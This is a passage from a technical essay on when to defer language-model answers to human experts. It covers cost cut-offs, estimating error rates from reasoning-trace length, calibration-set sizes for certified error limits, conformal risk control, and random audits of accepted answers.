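A human expert may share fewer of a language model's weaknesses than another language model would. Zellinger and Thomson speculate that many able mathematicians would do worse than a model on mechanical questions, which bore them, but better on questions that require imagination. They recommend choosing experts with an exam that contains only the harder questions. Suppose one candidate gets 2% of routine questions and 25% of hard ones wrong, and another gets 8% and 12% wrong. An exam with 90% routine questions would favor the first candidate, with an error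 rate of 4.3% against 8.4% for the second. But the second makes less than half as many errors on the hard questions, which are the ones a deferral system would send to an expert.

In 2023, Dvijotham and colleagues published CoDoC, a system for deferring diagnoses to clinicians, in *Nature Medicine*. Zellinger and Thomson cite it as work on the complementary strengths of experts and AI models, and contrast it with more recent systems that treat the expert as an infallible fallback, including a 2025 one for healthcare by Strong and colleagues. A hospital should expect an error rate at least as high as the one reported under that assumption.

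The expert's workload matters too. If a hard question takes 20 minutes, the 38 questions deferred from Qwen3 would take nearly 13 hours, and 100 would take about 33. A heavier workload might also make the expert less accurate. If *h* rose from 5% to 8% as deferrals increased from 38 to 100, the expected errors would rise from 5.9 to 10.

*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) measured how far an automatic score can reduce the number of resource-intensive checks, such as human inspection. On the hardest MATH problems, checking every proposed solution took 2.8 checks per problem and gave 63.5% accuracy, while the selective method took 2 checks and gave 60%. The saving was larger on Sudoku puzzles, where the score separated right from wrong more sharply. There, the method reduced checks per puzzle from 5.32 to 2.87, and accuracy fell only from 44.2% to 43.1%.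 The experiment treats the resource-intensive check as always correct, so it measures the amount of work but not how well people do it.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that the model's answer to a question is wrong, *c* the cost of an expert review, and *L* the cost of an error that reaches the user. Returning the model's answer costs *p* × *L* on average. Deferring costs *c* for the review plus *h* × *L* for the expert's own mistakes. Deferral is cheaper if *p* × *L* > *c* + *h* × *L*, or

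*p* > *h* + *c* / *L*

If the expert is wrong 5% of the time, a review costs $5 and an error costs $100, deferring a question costs less on average when the model's chance of error is above 0.05 + 5/100, or 10%. The expert's answer costs an average of $10, including the review. The model's answer costs an average of $20 if its chance of error is 20%, and $4 if it is 4%.

The cut-off falls as errors become more expensive, but never below the expert's own error rate. It is 5.05% if an error costs $10,000. If an error costs only $5, the cut-off exceeds 100%, so no question is worth reviewing.

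The expert's error rate can also vary with trace length. Deferring is then worthwhile only at lengths where *p* − *h* exceeds *c*/*L*. With the costs above, a question is worth deferring if the model gets it wrong 15% of the time and the expert 3%, but not if the rates are 40% and 38%. If the longest traces belong to questions that nobody can answer, the expert's time may be better spent on questions with moderately long traces.

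Kiyani and colleagues add the option of discarding an answer without a check, after which the model can try again. They prove that if the score is a calibrated probability and the check is always right, the best policy is to accept, discard or check each answer, whichever has the lowest expected cost at that score. Suppose a check costs $5, accepting a wrong answer costs $100 and discarding a right one costs $20. The system should then accept answers that have more than a 95% chance of being right, discard those below 25%, and have the expert check the rest.

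### Estimating the chance of an error from trace length

To estimate *p* at each trace length, an operator needs questions with known answers. The simplest method is to group them by trace length and count the errors in each group. The next table uses invented results for 1,000 questions and the costs above, so each deferred question costs $10 on average.

| Trace length (tokens) | Questions | Wrong answers | Error rate | Total cost if deferral starts at this group |
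|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 5,000 | 400 | 4 | 1% | $10,000 |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 300 | 9 | 3% | $6,400 |
| 10,000 to 15,000 | 150 | 9 | 6% | $4,300 |
| 15,000 to 20,000 | 100 | 12 | 12% | $3,700 |
| over 20,000 | 50 | 15 | 30% | $3,900 |

Without deferral, the 49 errors would cost $4,900. The cheapest threshold is 15,000 tokens, where the error rate rises above the 10% cut-off. The model got 12 of the 100 questions just above this threshold wrong, which is compatible with a true error rate of 6% to 20%, so it is unclear whether they should go to the expert. If the true rate were 8%, deferring them would waste only $200.

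Fitting a curve avoids the jumps between groups. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, compared several ways to turn stated confidence into a probability using 200 labelled questions. Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters, reduced the calibration error of one small model from 0.687 to 0.030. The same method could be used for length:

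*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* × log(tokens) + *b*)))

where the labelled questions determine *a* and *b*. Isotonic regression, which fits a step function, had similar calibration errors but merged an average of 20 confidence levels into about 5. This leaves fewer thresholds to choose from.

Both methods assume that the chance of an error only rises or only falls as the score increases. Marjanović and colleagues found that on some problems DeepSeek-R1's shortest traces were also less accurate, a pattern neither curve could represent. Plotting each group's error rate first would reveal such a pattern.

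### How many labelled questions a promise needs

The cost rule needs only a rough estimate, but some users want a guarantee that the error rate among accepted answers will stay below a limit. This requires a calibration set of labelled questions that were not used to design the score and that come from the same source as the questions the system will receive.

Suppose the threshold accepts *n* of the labelled answers and *k* of them are wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv use the exact binomial bound, which is the error rate *b* that solves

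Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *b*^*j* × (1 − *b*)^(*n* − *j*) = δ

where the sum runs over *j* from 0 to *k*, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* answers from *n*. The left side is the probability of seeing *k* errors or fewer if the true error rate is *b*. With δ = 5%, the operator can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most *b*.

With no errors, the equation becomes (1 − *b*)^*n* = δ. For a limit of 1% and δ = 0.05, *n* is log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1, so 299 accepted answers without an error are needed. Each error raises the number required. Trying several thresholds on the same questions also raises it, because one of them may look good by luck. The usual correction divides δ by the number of thresholds.

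| Errors among accepted answers | Accepted answers needed, one threshold fixed in advance | Accepted answers needed, best of ten thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 528 |
| 1 | 473 | 740 |
| 2 | 628 | 924 |

Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about ten trials for 1,000 labelled questions. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, with a 93.5% accurate network and about 5,000 labelled images. With an error limit of 1% at 99.9% confidence, the system accepted 79% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those it accepted.

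Correcting for the number of possible thresholds can change whether a threshold meets an error target. Li's 427 answers contained no errors, which puts the upper bound on the error rate at 0.7%, but only if the threshold was fixed in advance. Li read this point from a curve with a value at every 5% of coverage, which gives 20 possible thresholds. Correcting for all 20 raises the bound to 1.4%, which is too high to promise an error rate of at most 1%.

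An operator can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one set of labelled questions and testing only that threshold on another, as *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes for mathematics. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) also splits the labelled questions, but it uses the first set only to fix a list of candidate thresholds and chooses among them on the second, so it still needs the correction. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts with the strictest threshold, relaxes it step by step, and stops at the first one that fails the test. This fixed order also makes the correction unnecessary. For a limit of 1%, the strictest threshold would have to accept at least 299 labelled answers, or the procedure would fail at once.

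The test with 299 answers allows no errors, so a model is likely to pass only if its true error rate is well below the 1% limit. At a true error rate of 0.5%, the chance of passing is only 22%. An operator who wants a better chance needs either a larger calibration set or a stricter threshold, which sends more questions to the expert.

### A promise about the average

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, describe a method that needs fewer labelled questions but makes a weaker promise. Applied to deferral, it takes the highest length threshold that satisfies

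(*k* + 1) / (*N* + 1) ≤ α

where *k* is the number of wrong answers accepted, *N* is the number of labelled questions, including deferred ones, and α is the limit. For a limit of 1%, 99 questions with no accepted errors are enough, and 999 questions allow up to nine.

The guarantee covers wrong model answers as a share of all questions, which equals the system error rate if the expert is perfect. It holds only on average over the calibration sets an operator might have drawn, so the error rate with any particular set could exceed the guaranteed level. By the exact bound, nine errors in 999 questions are compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%.

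The method also requires that a more cautious threshold never increase the loss on any question. An imperfect expert breaks this condition, because the expert may get a question wrong that the model had right. The conditional error rate breaks it too, because deferring a question the model had right can raise that rate. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when the condition fails, the actual error can exceed the limit by a wide margin.

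Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to the conditional error rate. For limits below 50%, the guarantee becomes

conditional error rate ≤ α + 2 × (1 − α) × E[*K*] / (*N* + 1)

where *K* is the largest number of places in the ranking that the threshold moves when one question is removed from the data, and E[*K*] is its average. With 999 questions, a limit of 1% and an average *K* of 5, the added term is about 1 percentage point, which doubles the promised error rate. Angelopoulos expects *K* to be small if the score ranks answers reasonably well, and suggests estimating it by resampling the calibration set.

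### Single scores at strict error limits

A good bound cannot compensate for deferring too few questions. If the model's error rate is *e*, Kotte shows that any rule has to defer at least

(*e* − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions to meet a limit of α. Qwen3's 2.8% error rate and a limit of 1% give a minimum of 1.8%, or about 9 questions in 500. A model with a 42% error rate needs to defer at least 35.6% to get down to 10%.

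Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and error limit, using six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. At strict error limits, from 5% to about 20%, the most successful of three bounds could certify only 80 of them. The models' average error rate was above 30% on most datasets, so many questions had to be deferred.

Shen's results show that a small calibration set limits which error rates can be guaranteed. Eleven models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters stated their confidence on two sets of multiple-choice questions, giving 22 combinations of model and question set. With 200 labelled questions per set, the exact bound certified three combinations at an error limit of 20% and none at 10%. One of the three, Qwen2.5-14B on school science questions, had errors in only 8.1% of its accepted answers in the test. It probably met the 10% limit, but 200 questions were too few to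 prove it. Even if a model made no errors, 200 questions would be too few to certify a limit below 1.5%.

Some scores fail at strict error limits because the model is confidently wrong. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested scores based on how much a model's possible answers vary, using four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. On biomedical questions, Ministral 8B's error rate stayed at 15% or higher unless it refused nearly every question. When the researchers tuned the threshold to meet a strict error limit on one set of questions, the error rate on new questions was well above that limit. Adding a small classifier trained on labelled answers reduced errors and kept the error rate closer to the limit.

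A second score may be most useful among the answers that the first one accepts. *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nearly all of its score's information about errors came from answers to which the model had given a high probability. Among the more confident half of answers, rejecting the half that did worse on the new score cut the error rate of the rest roughly in half on two question sets. Fitting one formula to all the answers missed this benefit. A system based on length could similarly apply a second score only to short traces, instead of adding the two scores for every question.

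None of these four studies tested trace length, and most of the models were not trained to reason at length, so the error rates may not carry over, but the risk of confident errors does. In the data from Zhai and colleagues, accepting only the tenth of DeepSeek-R1's answers with the shortest traces would still leave an error rate of 20%. An operator should check how often answers with the shortest traces are wrong before promising a low error rate.

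### Checking accepted answers at random

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applied the exact bound to language models that grade other models' answers, and the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed at or below the limit in every setting tested. But the bound assumes that new questions resemble the calibration set and that the model and its settings stay the same, and trace lengths can shift for many reasons. Kotte applied thresholds set on one dataset to another in 16 cases where the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the limit. In 14 cases, the error rate among accepted answers still exceeded the limit.

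Adjusting the threshold after each answer did not prevent these 14 failures, although it worked much better when the data changed gradually. It also requires someone to check whether each accepted answer was right, which is the work deferral is meant to save.

Less obvious problems can also invalidate a guarantee. If 299 labelled questions come from 30 documents, they provide less evidence than 299 independent questions. Wrong labels distort the error count. If an operator changes the prompt after seeing the results and retests on the same questions, they have in effect tried a second threshold.

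Reviewing only the deferred questions will not reveal any of this, because the errors that matter are in the accepted answers. Kiyani and colleagues therefore have their system send a small random share of accepted answers for checking. Suppose a system accepts 1,000 answers a day and an expert checks 20 of them at random, or 300 over 15 days. If the true error rate is the promised 1%, we expect three errors among those 300, and if it has risen to 3%, we expect nine. An alarm that goes off at seven errors would detect the increase about 80% of the time and give a false alarm in about 3% of 15-day periods when the rate is still 1%.

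The expert can check more of the answers whose traces fall just below the length threshold, where errors are probably more common, as long as the operator corrects for the uneven sampling. If the expert checks 10% of the longer accepted traces and 1% of the shorter ones, the operator should count each error found as 10 errors among the longer traces and 100 among the shorter ones. Kiyani and colleagues use the same weighting to adjust their thresholds automatically.

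The method provably keeps the share of wrong answers that are accepted near a chosen limit for any sequence of questions, but the guarantee is loose when the model makes few errors. With 10% of accepted answers checked and 95% confidence, one term of the guarantee's margin is still about 30 percentage points after 1,000 wrong answers. A model with a 3% error rate would need more than 33,000 questions to produce 1,000 wrong answers. In the experiments, the shares of wrong answers accepted settled near the 15% limit, much closer than the proof requires.

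An imperfect expert will miss some errors in these checks too. If the expert overlooks one wrong answer in five, the measured error rate will be a fifth too low. Giving a random sample of questions to a second expert provides a rough estimate of *h*. Two experts who each independently get 5% of the questions wrong would disagree on about 10% of them, but comparing their answers would not reveal mistakes they both make.
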